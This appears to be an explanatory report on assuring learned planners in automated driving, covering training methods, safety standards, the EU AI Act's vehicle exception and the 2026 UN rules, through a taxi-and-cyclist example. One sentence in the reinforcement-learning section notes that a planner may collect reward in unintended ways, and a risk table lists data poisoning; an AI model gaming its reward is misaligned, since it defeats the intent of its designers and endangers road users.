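# Assuring machine-learning components in automated driving: from the EU Trustworthy AI guidelines to tests of vehicle behaviour

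## What a learned driving component is and what it means to assure one

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human at the controls. Most such systems contain learned components, which engineers build by training a model, usually a neural network, on recorded or simulated driving instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule. The planner can be a learned component. It chooses the vehicle's manoeuvre and trajectory, and so determines how much room a cyclist gets or whether a pedestrian has to wait. Assuring a planner means giving other people (an approval authority, a city, the cyclist) justified confidence that it has the properties its manufacturer claims. Car makers have assured software for decades, but their methods depend on someone having first written down what the software should do and then written code that does it.

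### The driving task

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an automated driving system (ADS) by its ability to perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis within a specific operational design domain (ODD). The driving task consists of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It excludes scheduling the trip and choosing the destination. The ODD is the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system: the area, the time of day, the weather, and the kind of road and traffic.

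The European Commission distinguishes operational functions in the driving task, such as holding the lane or braking for a sudden hazard, from tactical ones. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, an amendment of March 2026, specifies the tactical functions: deciding whether to overtake, when to begin and at what speed, and carrying out the manoeuvre. The planner does much of this tactical work.

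*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) separates driver assistance from automated driving by the levels of SAE, an engineering society whose scale the industry uses. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, so a car that keeps its lane and its distance while the driver supervises is not an ADS. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving. At level 3 a backup driver stands ready, while at levels 4 and 5 the people on board are passengers, or the vehicle is empty. The distinction matters for assurance because an attentive driver can catch some of an assistance system's mistakes, but a driverless taxi has no driver to do so. The 2022 regulation permits a remote operator, who may assist the vehicle but may not drive it.

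### From sensors to steering

Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, divides the software into a chain of five steps. Sensing collects raw data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Perception turns the data into a description of the scene, including lanes, vehicles and people. Prediction estimates what other road users will do next. Planning computes a trajectory, a path with a time for each point. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Fernández Llorca and colleagues add localisation, which places the vehicle on a digital map, and layers for communicating with people and for system management, which covers faults and records. They judge that AI predominates in localisation, perception, planning and communication, is used less in control, and appears only occasionally in system management.

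Planning itself has three stages in the account of Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*. Route planning finds the way through the street network, and established shortest-path algorithms do it well. Behaviour planning picks a manoeuvre such as following, changing lanes or yielding. Trajectory planning works out the exact motion, and in its classical form it is an optimisation problem. The software looks for the control inputs u (acceleration and steering) that

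minimise J₁(x₁, u₁) + J₂(x₂, u₂) + … + Jₙ(xₙ)

subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), with every xᵢ in the collision-free space.

Here xᵢ is the state of the vehicle at step i, f is a model of how the vehicle responds to its controls, and J is a cost function that engineers choose to penalise undesirable motion, such as delay or harsh braking. Further constraints keep quantities such as speed and steering within bounds. An assessor can read the cost function, the constraints and the region that the engineers ruled out. By "planner", engineers usually mean the behaviour and trajectory stages. A learned planner replaces some or all of the readable parts with a trained network.

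### Where the learning stops

Many vehicles use machine learning for perception but not for planning. A neural network finds the cyclist in the camera image, and hand-written rules and optimisation determine how the vehicle responds. Hu and colleagues rate this arrangement highly for explainability and verification, but they say its safety depends on how complete the rules are and call it brittle in situations that nobody programmed for.

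A modular system can also contain a learned planner. Perception still gives the planner a list of objects, and the controller still receives a trajectory, so engineers can log and check the planner's inputs and outputs. Only the mapping between them is learned. Hu and colleagues report that developers often limit learning further, to the choice of manoeuvre, and keep a conventional method underneath as a safeguard. Modularity also has drawbacks. Kapse notes that a detector typically passes on a box and a label but drops the surrounding context, which might have helped the planner, and that an error early in the chain affects the later modules.

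An end-to-end system is a single learned model that goes from sensor data to a trajectory or to control commands. As early as 1989, ALVINN, a road-following vehicle that Kapse describes, steered using a network with 29 hidden units that took input from a coarse camera image and a laser range finder. The term has since broadened. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that many current systems called end-to-end keep recognisable intermediate outputs, such as detected objects or a map of occupied space. They count as end-to-end because training tunes all the parts together for the final driving plan. An assessor may therefore be able to inspect these intermediate outputs, but a sensible-looking map does not prove that the plan depends on it in a sensible way.

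### Two ways to train a planner

*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) names imitation learning and reinforcement learning as the two most prominent approaches to end-to-end driving, and developers of modular planners use them as well.

Imitation learning trains the planner to copy expert drivers. The data are pairs of a state s, the situation, and an action a, what the driver did in it. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, training searches for the network parameters θ that make the recorded actions as likely as possible. Formally, it maximises the sum of log π(a | s; θ) over all recorded pairs, where π(a | s; θ) is the probability that the planner assigns to action a in state s. Hu and colleagues observe that behavioural cloning is already common in commercial use, because manufacturers and their large suppliers can gather the necessary driving data. Later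 systems also give the planner a navigation command, because the same camera image may call for different actions depending on whether the route goes left or right. In all these versions, training measures only how closely the planner matches the recorded drivers, and the formula has no term for collisions or traffic rules. Small deviations can also compound once the vehicle enters situations that are rare in the recordings.

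Reinforcement learning does not need recorded driving. The planner acts, typically in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its parameters to increase the total reward over time. Engineers express their intentions through the reward function, for example by giving points for progress towards the destination and a penalty for a collision. Because the reward is a score, it permits trade-offs that a rule would forbid. A planner may also collect reward in ways that nobody wanted. Kapse adds that the method uses data less efficiently than imitation and requires a lot of computation, which is one reason why some researchers train by imitation first and then refine the result by reinforcement. Guan and colleagues see reinforcement learning more as a supplement to imitation than as a replacement, useful for interacting with other traffic and recovering from the planner's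 own errors.

### Why tracing requirements to code no longer works

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, follows a V-shaped scheme. Engineers start at the top left by deriving safety requirements from hazards, then refine them level by level into small units of software. They then work up the right side, verifying each unit, and then each assembly of units, against the specification at the same level. An assessor who wants to know why the vehicle brakes for a stationary object can trace the hazard to the requirement, then to the lines of code and the test that ran them.

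Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined what happens to this scheme when a trained model replaces a unit. The scheme assumes a complete specification of the unit, but a trained model has a training set instead, which is incomplete because it is a finite collection of examples. Training does not count as verification either, since it constructs the model to fit those examples. They also reviewed the 75 software techniques in the 2011 edition of the standard and found that about 40% of the 34 that concern single units do not apply to a trained model. For instance, the rule against using a variable name for several purposes does not apply to a network made up of numerical weights. Techniques that treat the software as a closed box, such as tests at boundary values, still apply unchanged.

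The count comes from an old edition, but the problem remains. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) still says that conventional functional safety standards have failed to address the distinctive features of machine-learned software, though newer guidance has begun to do so.

Salay and colleagues note that retraining makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment, because the same training data can yield a different network on a second run. They also find that an end-to-end system has no units in the usual sense, because any internal structure emerges in training and may change in the next version. They recommended that the standard not encourage such systems. Research has nonetheless moved towards them, and by 2024 Fernández Llorca and colleagues were describing end-to-end deep learning as increasingly predominant in planning.

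Salay and colleagues doubt that anyone can write the missing specification for perception, since people recognise a pedestrian partly from examples and not from a list of necessary and sufficient conditions. Partial specifications are possible. If pedestrians are always under nine feet tall, software can discard any taller detection. For behaviour, much of what people expect of a driver is already written down, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a "specification bottleneck": the requirements are scattered across regulations, engineering documents, operating procedures and incident reports, and some are expectations that nobody has written down. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) calls a complete specification in advance unrealistic where the environment is open-ended.

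Not all of these difficulties come from machine learning. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has said that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the V-model of development. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) reply in *What's Really Different with AI?* that the open world breaks it too, whatever kind of software is driving. Their example is a vehicle that passes a row of parked cars while a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. If the specification omits the fact that parked cars can hide people, either a hand-written or a learned planner may drive past too fast. The argument is convincing about the omission, but the two kinds of planner differ in how it is repaired. An engineer can add a rule to a hand-written planner and point to it afterwards. For a learned planner, Nolte and colleagues suggest requiring the training data to contain labelled occluded areas, and testing must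 then show whether the new data changed the driving. ISO/PAS 8800, a recent specification for AI in road vehicles, requires a traceable link between safety requirements for the whole vehicle and requirements for the AI inside it but, as they point out, gives no method for making one.

### Assurance, safety and trustworthiness

Nolte and colleagues use an international standard's definition of assurance, which is grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be satisfied. Assurance therefore needs a definite claim and grounds that somebody else can examine. A million uneventful kilometres may make a manufacturer confident, but they are weak grounds if the vehicles encountered few cyclists or if the manufacturer has since retrained the planner.

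The manufacturer sets out these grounds in a safety case. *safety case* (2023), an entry in the British standards body BSI's vocabulary for automated vehicles, defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. So a safety case for a taxi service in one town does not cover the same vehicle on a motorway. A draft global regulation from a working party of the UN Economic Commission for Europe required manufacturers to submit claims, arguments and supporting evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. In June 2026, UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) that the responsible UN forum had adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems.

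Safety has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. In *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), MISRA, which issues guidelines for automotive software, limits it to preventing harm to people. The European Commission asks for freedom from unreasonable risk, and calls a risk unreasonable if the overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This criterion compares total risk and does not address who bears it. The Commission also separates functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by a malfunction, from operational safety, which concerns hazards that arise without one. If a planner passes too close to a cyclist while every sensor and computer works as intended, the hazard is one of operational safety, as is much of the difficulty with learned planners.

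Trustworthiness is broader than safety. In *Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, uses the word for a framework of principles and criteria rather than in its literal sense. The framework comes from the EU's high-level expert group on AI, whose seven requirements include technical robustness and safety, human oversight, privacy, fairness and accountability. A taxi could pass every cyclist at a generous distance and still fail these requirements, for instance by storing identifiable footage of the cyclists unnecessarily, or by leaving no record from which an investigator could reconstruct a crash. But Nolte and colleagues mention broader definitions of harm that cover damage to people's values, including mishandled encounters with emergency crews. Under such a definition, parts of trustworthiness become questions of safety.

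### A taxi behind a cyclist

An ordinary manoeuvre illustrates all of these ideas. An automated taxi is carrying a passenger through a German town at 50 km/h. It operates at level 4 within a predefined area, a use that the EU regulation covers, and nobody on board can take over. Its system is modular, with a learned planner between perception and control. The street has one lane in each direction. A cyclist is riding ahead in the taxi's lane at 15 km/h, and traffic is coming the other way.

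The taxi travels at 13.9 metres per second and the cyclist at 4.2, so the gap between them shrinks by 9.7 metres every second. The usual measure of urgency is time to collision, which for one road user following another is the distance between them divided by the difference in their speeds. If the taxi is 50 metres behind the cyclist and neither changes speed, it will reach the cyclist in 50 / 9.7 seconds, or a little over five. An oncoming car also travelling at 50 km/h approaches the taxi at 27.8 metres per second.

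Perception supplies the positions and speeds of the cyclist and the oncoming vehicles, and prediction estimates where each will be over the next few seconds. The planner can slow the taxi and follow the cyclist, or overtake. If it overtakes, it has to choose when to pull out, how far to move across, how fast to pass and when to return to the lane.

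## Finding out which laws and standards apply

Authorities do not approve planners. They approve a type of vehicle with regard to its driving system, and whatever the law demands of the planner reaches it through that approval. A manufacturer who wants to know what binds the taxi's planner therefore has to start from the vehicle and the place where it will drive:

1. Establish who drives. If a human supervises and stays responsible, the rules for driver assistance apply instead.
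2. Find out whether the country approves vehicles before sale or lets manufacturers certify their own.
3. Match the vehicle to a category, use case and production volume that the approval rules cover.
4. Check what general legislation on AI adds for a component of this kind.
5. Look up the legal status of every text found so far, since some are in force, some are drafts and some never bind anyone directly.
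6. Choose the technical standards that will support the evidence.

The taxi has no driver, so the rules for driver assistance do not cover it. The United Nations regulation on driver control assistance systems, for example, leaves responsibility with a driver who must monitor the road at all times. The European Commission left Level 3 systems, which need a backup driver, out of its 2022 regulation because it intended to rely on UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping. A car approved under No. 157 drives itself while the system is active, although Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists the regulation under driver assistance.

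The taxi will drive in Germany, where EU law requires approval before a vehicle goes on the market.

### The AI Act and its exception for vehicles

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its most detailed product requirements on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws and those laws require a third party to assess the product. The taxi's planner meets both conditions, because its failure endangers people and the vehicle needs type-approval. One would expect the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight and robustness to apply.

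The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to automated vehicles. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections, and the high-risk requirements apply in full only to products covered by Section A. Section B lists transport legislation, including Regulation (EU) 2018/858 on the type-approval of motor vehicles and Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 on their general safety. For high-risk systems in Section B products, Article 2(2) excludes nearly all of the Act. The provisions that still apply are little more than the rule for classifying systems as high-risk, a review clause and a group of articles that amend the transport laws.

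Article 107 amends Regulation 2018/858 and Article 109 amends Regulation 2019/2144. Both require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts further rules on AI safety components. A manufacturer has nothing to comply with until the Commission adopts such rules, and the phrase "take into account" leaves the Commission some freedom over how much of the requirements to include.

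Article 109 of the AI Act concerns rules made under Article 11(2) of Regulation 2019/2144. The Commission used Article 11(2) to adopt both its 2022 regulation on ADS and the amendment of March 2026. In the recitals to the amendment, the Commission does not mention the AI Act. The reasons it gives are technological progress, the particular needs of automated parking and alignment with UN rules.

The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law that the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly affects timing. The proposal moved the start of the high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028 at the latest. This delay makes little difference to the taxi, since those requirements already don't apply to it under Article 2(2). The proposal left road vehicles in Section B and allowed makers of Section B products to test AI in real-world conditions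 under voluntary agreements with the Commission and member states. Exact dates are best taken from the Act's consolidated text, not from the proposal.

The exception depends on the component, so other AI in the same taxi can still fall under the Act. For example, a voice assistant that chats with passengers is not a safety component, so its provider must normally make sure people know they are talking to a machine.

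### EU type-approval

The main binding text for the taxi's driving system is therefore the Commission's 2022 regulation, as amended. It covers passenger and goods vehicles in three use cases: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, running between fixed points on a predefined route, and automated parking. The taxi falls under the first. The use cases don't include a private car that drives itself wherever its owner chooses.

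The manufacturer applies with an information document that describes the ODD, the software architecture and how the system handles failures. In it, the manufacturer also states that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk, and explains how it verified this and which scenarios it selected. The European Commission classes scenarios as nominal, critical or failure. Overtaking the cyclist on a clear road is a nominal scenario for the taxi. It becomes critical if low sun blinds the cameras, and a failure scenario if a camera stops working. The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, then assesses the system against the regulation's technical specifications. The Commission asks for this documentation because it considers the systems too complex to assess with performance requirements and tests alone.

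Since 2022, driverless vehicles have entered the EU market through a small-series scheme, which exempts them from certain type-approval rules but limits registrations of each vehicle type to 1,500 a year across the Union. The Commission had planned to adopt requirements for unlimited series by July 2024. In March 2026 it judged that it could lift the limit, but only for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself between a drop-off point and a parking space. For this use, solutions for large-scale production already existed, and UN rules on steering and braking had been extended to "dual-mode" vehicles, which a person can also drive.

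The European Commission added an annex of requirements for parking systems. The vehicle may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path. The Commission left the manufacturer to specify the safety distance and the approval authority to set the pass and fail criteria.

None of this exempts a taxi that travels at 50 km/h on a public street from the limit of 1,500. A fleet for one town would stay well within that limit, but a service in a dozen large cities might exceed it.

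Type-approval does not include permission to operate. Under the 2022 regulation, member states can still regulate the circulation of fully automated vehicles and the safety of their operation in local transport services. Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires the competent authority to approve each operating area.

### Two UN texts and their legal force

The EU rules will probably change again soon, because the UN has written its own. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes two June 2026 texts from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR No. 26). Their technical content is largely the same, but they rest on different treaties.

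Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement among countries that mostly approve vehicles before sale, including the EU, Japan and South Korea. A regulation under this agreement binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. GTR No. 26 is a template for national law under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency NHTSA, each party should start a process to adopt all or part of a global technical regulation into national law, and a party that finds it cannot do so gives WP.29 its reasons in writing.

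The UN voted for both texts in June, but news reports that it "adopted" them are misleading about their legal status. In its formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still calls Regulation No. 185 a draft. The draft counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months, by 30 January 2027, and it would enter into force on the day of adoption. A country can also object for itself alone, or announce that it will not apply the regulation from that date. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, which cannot be right for Regulation No. 185.

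The parties established GTR No. 26 on 24 June 2026, according to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), part of an online catalogue of vehicle regulations. Twelve parties, including the EU, China, the United States and Russia, voted for it, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. It has no waiting period for objections, but it binds no manufacturer until a country writes it into domestic law.

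Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add Regulation No. 185 to its type-approval framework soon, after which manufacturers would need approval under it to sell vehicles at level 3 or above. Until then, the taxi's manufacturer applies for approval under the 2022 regulation.

### What the UN texts require, and the numbers they leave out

NHTSA lists the main parts of the draft GTR as requirements for performing the driving task, requirements for safe interaction with users, duties for the manufacturer, rules for the test environment, the safety case, and monitoring after deployment. The manufacturer's main duty is to run a safety management system, a set of audited processes for finding and controlling risks over the whole life of the ADS. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 that the texts rely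 more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring after deployment than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

The UN's overall standard is that the ADS must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. The EU's 2022 regulation compares the ADS with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service, and some drivers of such vehicles are tired or distracted. The UN wording therefore looks stricter, but how much stricter depends on how a manufacturer makes it measurable. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers should explain how they apply it, and no single approach is preferred. Two companies could therefore derive different clearances for the same cyclist while both following the guidance.

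Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), also from a law firm, notes that the draft GTR prescribes no single performance metric, such as a maximum number of crashes per million kilometres. The texts do contain some numbers. A proposal of May 2026, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), set a deceleration of 4 m/s² in an annex table on falling back to a safe stop, and a recording interval of −7 to +7 seconds for images. The working party adopted a revised version of that proposal. A vehicle braking at 4 m/s² from 50 km/h stops in about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres. These figures specify details of a stop or a recording, but they do not limit how often a planner may misjudge an overtaking manoeuvre.

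The approach avoids a fixed list of tests, which would encourage manufacturers to train for the tests and could not suit every ODD. However, much depends on the individual assessor, and the texts do not yet give assessors consistent support. According to a British paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. WP.29 plans to adopt a guidance document in March 2027, and amendments from a second phase of drafting are due by January 2029.

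### Artificial intelligence in the UN rules

Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, calls the new framework technology-neutral. Its requirements concern the vehicle's behaviour and the manufacturer's processes, and apply equally to learned and hand-written planners. Sandhu and colleagues identify one provision that bears directly on machine learning, the assumption that the software will not change its driving in real time by learning in the vehicle. They list this under the heading of a prohibition on self-modifying AI, which overstates it, because the manufacturer can still retrain the planner in a data centre and send the new version to the fleet under the rules for software updates.

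End-to-end systems will challenge this neutrality. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the drafting group examine them separately, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In its paper, Japan cites the difficulty of seeing how such a system reaches a decision, reproducing its behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. It suggests identifying the problems first, then considering requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and only then amending the texts. The United Kingdom has explored letting a supplier obtain approval for an ADS as a separate unit, which would bring approval closer to the component level. Its paper warns that suppliers might withhold information from vehicle makers and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

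A different UN group deals with AI itself. WP.29 decided to create it in March 2025 on a proposal from the United Kingdom and Germany. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the EU insisted that the group's results should not prejudge later regulation. The group is writing a non-binding reference document for manufacturers and authorities. A draft from April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), defines AI-based systems as connectionist systems trained with machine-learning algorithms, which in practice means neural networks. The group's catalogue from the same month lists 23 risks in five life-cycle stages, with standards or frameworks that address each risk. The United Kingdom then proposed adding organisational risks that apply to all the stages, and the May draft included a category for the whole system.

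The table gives examples of risks from the May draft, with an illustration of each for the taxi.

| Stage | Risks in the draft | What it could mean for the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Insufficient documentation and governance | Nobody recorded which version of the data trained the planner |
| Specification | Improper definition of the intended use | The description of the service omits streets where cyclists ride side by side |
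| Model and training | Black-box behaviour, lack of robustness | Engineers cannot explain why the taxi pulled out, or a trivial change in its input reverses the decision |
| Data | Data poisoning, distribution shift | The recordings come from summer, and the taxi drives in winter |
| Verification and validation | Insufficient test coverage | Every overtaking test takes place on a straight road |
| Use on the road | Concept drift, limited failure detection | Cargo bikes become common, and nobody notices that the planner handles them badly |

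In June the group restricted the document's use cases to driving functions (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), so it covers planners but no longer covers driver monitoring. The version sent to WP.29 that month, GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, lists seven risks for the whole system alone, including "process drift". WP.29 then extended the group's mandate by one year. The formal document is due in June 2027, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that it must be submitted twelve weeks ahead, so the text has to be ready by about March.

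The Netherlands has proposed going further in a paper of October 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The paper recommends an "AI management system" alongside the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. Manufacturers would have to show that they have sound processes for handling data, developing and validating models, controlling changes and monitoring the results. One advantage, according to the paper, is that regulators would need neither AI-specific product tests nor a new approval for each model update.

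This would suit a company that retrains its planner every month. But a well-run process can still produce a planner that passes cyclists more closely than the previous version did, and only a test of the new version's driving would reveal this. The proposal also has to be reconciled with WP.29's own position that software updates stemming from AI must not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification (GlobalAutoRegs, *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles*, 2024). Whether a retrained planner needs renewed certification would then depend largely on what counts as a significant change.

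### What the technical standards cover

Standards from ISO, the international standards body, and UL, a US safety organisation, are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. Manufacturers follow them because authorities that ask for evidence of safe development will want to see a recognised method.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) explains what each of the main automotive standards covers. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard by severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3), and a table converts the ratings into an integrity level from A to D, where D demands the most rigorous development. Hazards below A are labelled QM, for ordinary quality management.

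Suppose a computer fault makes the taxi swerve towards the cyclist while overtaking. The injuries could be fatal (S3), the taxi meets cyclists constantly (E4), and nobody on board can intervene (C3), so the table gives level D. If an attentive driver could easily correct the same swerve (C1), the level would drop to B.

ISO 21448 covers operational safety, which it calls "safety of the intended functionality". For example, a planner may pass too close because the drivers in its training data did so, a hazard that ISO 26262 does not address. ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse. Engineers have to estimate the remaining risk and compare it with an acceptance criterion, such as that the system must be at least as good overall as what it replaces.

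Abbaspour and colleagues, who work for the chip maker Qualcomm, warn against treating a QM label as proof of safety. Their example is a level 2 hands-off driving feature that switches on because the perception software wrongly judges the road to be suitable. The ISO 26262 analysis gave QM because the driver remains in charge, but the ISO 21448 analysis found a hazard that could cause severe injuries and required further work. They see ISO/PAS 8800 as a complement to both standards.

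| Standard | What it covers | What it misses for a learned planner |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | Unsafe driving when nothing has failed |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from functional limits and foreseeable misuse | A detailed method for specifying data and training a model |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components over their life cycle | The safety requirements for the whole vehicle, which it takes as its starting point |
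| ISO/TS 5083 | Design, verification and validation of a complete ADS at levels 3 and 4 | Detailed treatment of the learned component itself |
| UL 4600 | What a safety case for a vehicle without a supervising driver should address | Pass/fail criteria for driving performance |

The taxi's manufacturer would need several of these standards together. None of them specifies how much room the taxi must leave the cyclist, so the manufacturer has to determine that distance from traffic law and its own reasoning about risk.

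### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and no authority approves a vehicle type in advance. NHTSA can investigate and order recalls afterwards. Inside Global Tech found no federal safety rule for ADS in force in May 2026. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and safety management, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that the agency will take comments until July 2027. Individual states decide whether driverless vehicles may operate on their roads. If the taxi were to drive in an American city, its manufacturer would first check the state's permit rules.

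The United Kingdom approves vehicles in advance and is likely to draw on the UN texts for technical requirements. Gardner explains that the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds domestic rules for authorising vehicles, licensing operators and regulating vehicles in use, but the government still has to write much of the secondary legislation.

### Which instruments could refuse the taxi

In Germany the approval authority can refuse to approve the taxi under Regulation 2022/1426 if the driving system does not meet the technical specifications, or if the manufacturer fails to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The whole vehicle also needs approval under Regulation 2018/858, which can be refused because of something unrelated to the planner, such as the brakes. The authority responsible for the operating area can keep an approved taxi out of the town. The small-series limit can block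 a taxi only after the first 1,500 of the same type in one year.

An assessor cannot use Regulation No. 185 to refuse approval until it enters into force, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest if the objection period runs in full. GTR No. 26 does not bind the manufacturer, and the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to the planner. The UN reference document on AI, the EU guidelines and the technical standards can inform an assessor's judgement, but they do not give anyone the power to refuse approval. An assessor who distrusts the planner's training data would have to base a refusal on the 2022 regulation and explain why, with such data, the manufacturer has not shown that the taxi is free from unreasonable risk.

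## Turning the seven EU requirements into claims about a planner

Nobody can use the EU guidelines to keep the taxi off the road, but the guidelines cover matters that an engineer working through a vehicle regulation might never raise, such as whether a passenger can ask the taxi to stay behind the cyclist. An assessor can do little with words such as "agency" and "fairness" until somebody turns them into claims about the planner that a test or an audit could show to be false.

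### The guidelines and their questionnaire

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed in 2018 with 52 members from research, industry and civil society, published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in April 2019. The group calls an AI system trustworthy if the system is lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life. Robustness is both technical and social, because a well-meant system can still do harm. The guidelines give no legal advice, so they focus on ethics and robustness.

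They start from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means that people affected by a decision can learn enough about it to contest it. From these the group derived seven requirements:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions about the system and intervene in what it does.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system resists attack, works accurately and reliably, and has a fallback plan.
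3. Privacy and data governance: its makers protect personal data and control the quality of all data and who has access to them.
4. Transparency: its makers can trace and explain its decisions, and people know that they are dealing with AI.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias, people of all abilities can use it, and those affected have a say in its design.
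6. Societal and environmental well-being: its makers consider the effects on the environment, on work and on democracy.
7. Accountability: outsiders can audit the system, and people whom it harms can obtain redress.

The guidelines are voluntary. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) traces them through the recitals of the AI Act, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law without imposing duties. According to recital 7, the Act takes the guidelines into account. Recital 27 discusses the seven requirements, and recital 165 encourages providers to adopt further requirements of this kind voluntarily. The Commission based its proposal for the Act on only a subset of the seven, according to the JRC. Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir (2024), writing before the Act was final, therefore go too far in *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems*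 when they present all seven as legal duties for high-risk systems. In any case, the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to the taxi.

In July 2020 the expert group followed up with the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a questionnaire with sections for each of the seven requirements. More than 350 stakeholders helped pilot an earlier version, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). Developers fill it in themselves, and nobody has to check their answers.

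### What the questions mean for a vehicle

The expert group wrote ALTAI for AI systems of every kind, so its questions had to be interpreted for vehicles. Fernández Llorca and Gómez (2021) did this for the JRC in *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, which they believed was the first attempt. They condensed ALTAI into 70 coded criteria, of which 22 concern technical robustness and safety and only five concern transparency. (One criterion, on mistaking a machine for a person, appears under two requirements.) They rated each criterion as critical in the short term, important in the medium term, or having an impact in the long term. This scale combines importance with timing, and the ratings are the two researchers' qualitative judgement. They are a reasonable guide to where to begin, but an assessor could not use them as weights.

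An automated vehicle contains several AI systems. Fernández Llorca and Gómez assessed the vehicle as a whole rather than each system, partly because this is more feasible, though they concede that separate assessments would better suit the differences between the systems. Their results therefore apply to the whole taxi, and a manufacturer still has to work out how they apply to the planner.

Some of the questions fit a driverless vehicle badly:

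- Passengers can hardly mistake the taxi's software for a human driver. Fernández Llorca and Gómez see room for such confusion only where a person drives the vehicle remotely.
- ALTAI has questions about training the people who oversee the system, but at levels 4 and 5 nobody on board oversees the driving. People outside partly take over the role, since a pedestrian who steps into the road makes the vehicle brake. Some may exploit this once they know that the vehicle will always stop.
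- Privacy questions assume that people can consent to the use of their data. The taxi cannot ask a cyclist for consent, so its manufacturer has to process the images in real time without keeping them, or remove whatever identifies the cyclist.
- One criterion is adherence to ALTAI itself, which Fernández Llorca and Gómez advise readers to interpret carefully, to avoid going round in circles.

They also found that the requirements differ widely in maturity. They listed established measures for motion planning, including time to collision, passenger comfort and compliance with traffic rules, but noted that new measures are needed for the interaction between people and vehicles. Test procedures had no scenarios for assessing oversight, transparency or fairness, a finding the JRC repeated in 2022. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) still found no published requirements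 specific to AI in automated driving and used general ones instead, such as the EU's. ISO/PAS 8800 has since filled part of the gap for safety, but not for the other requirements.

### A trial on an emergency brake

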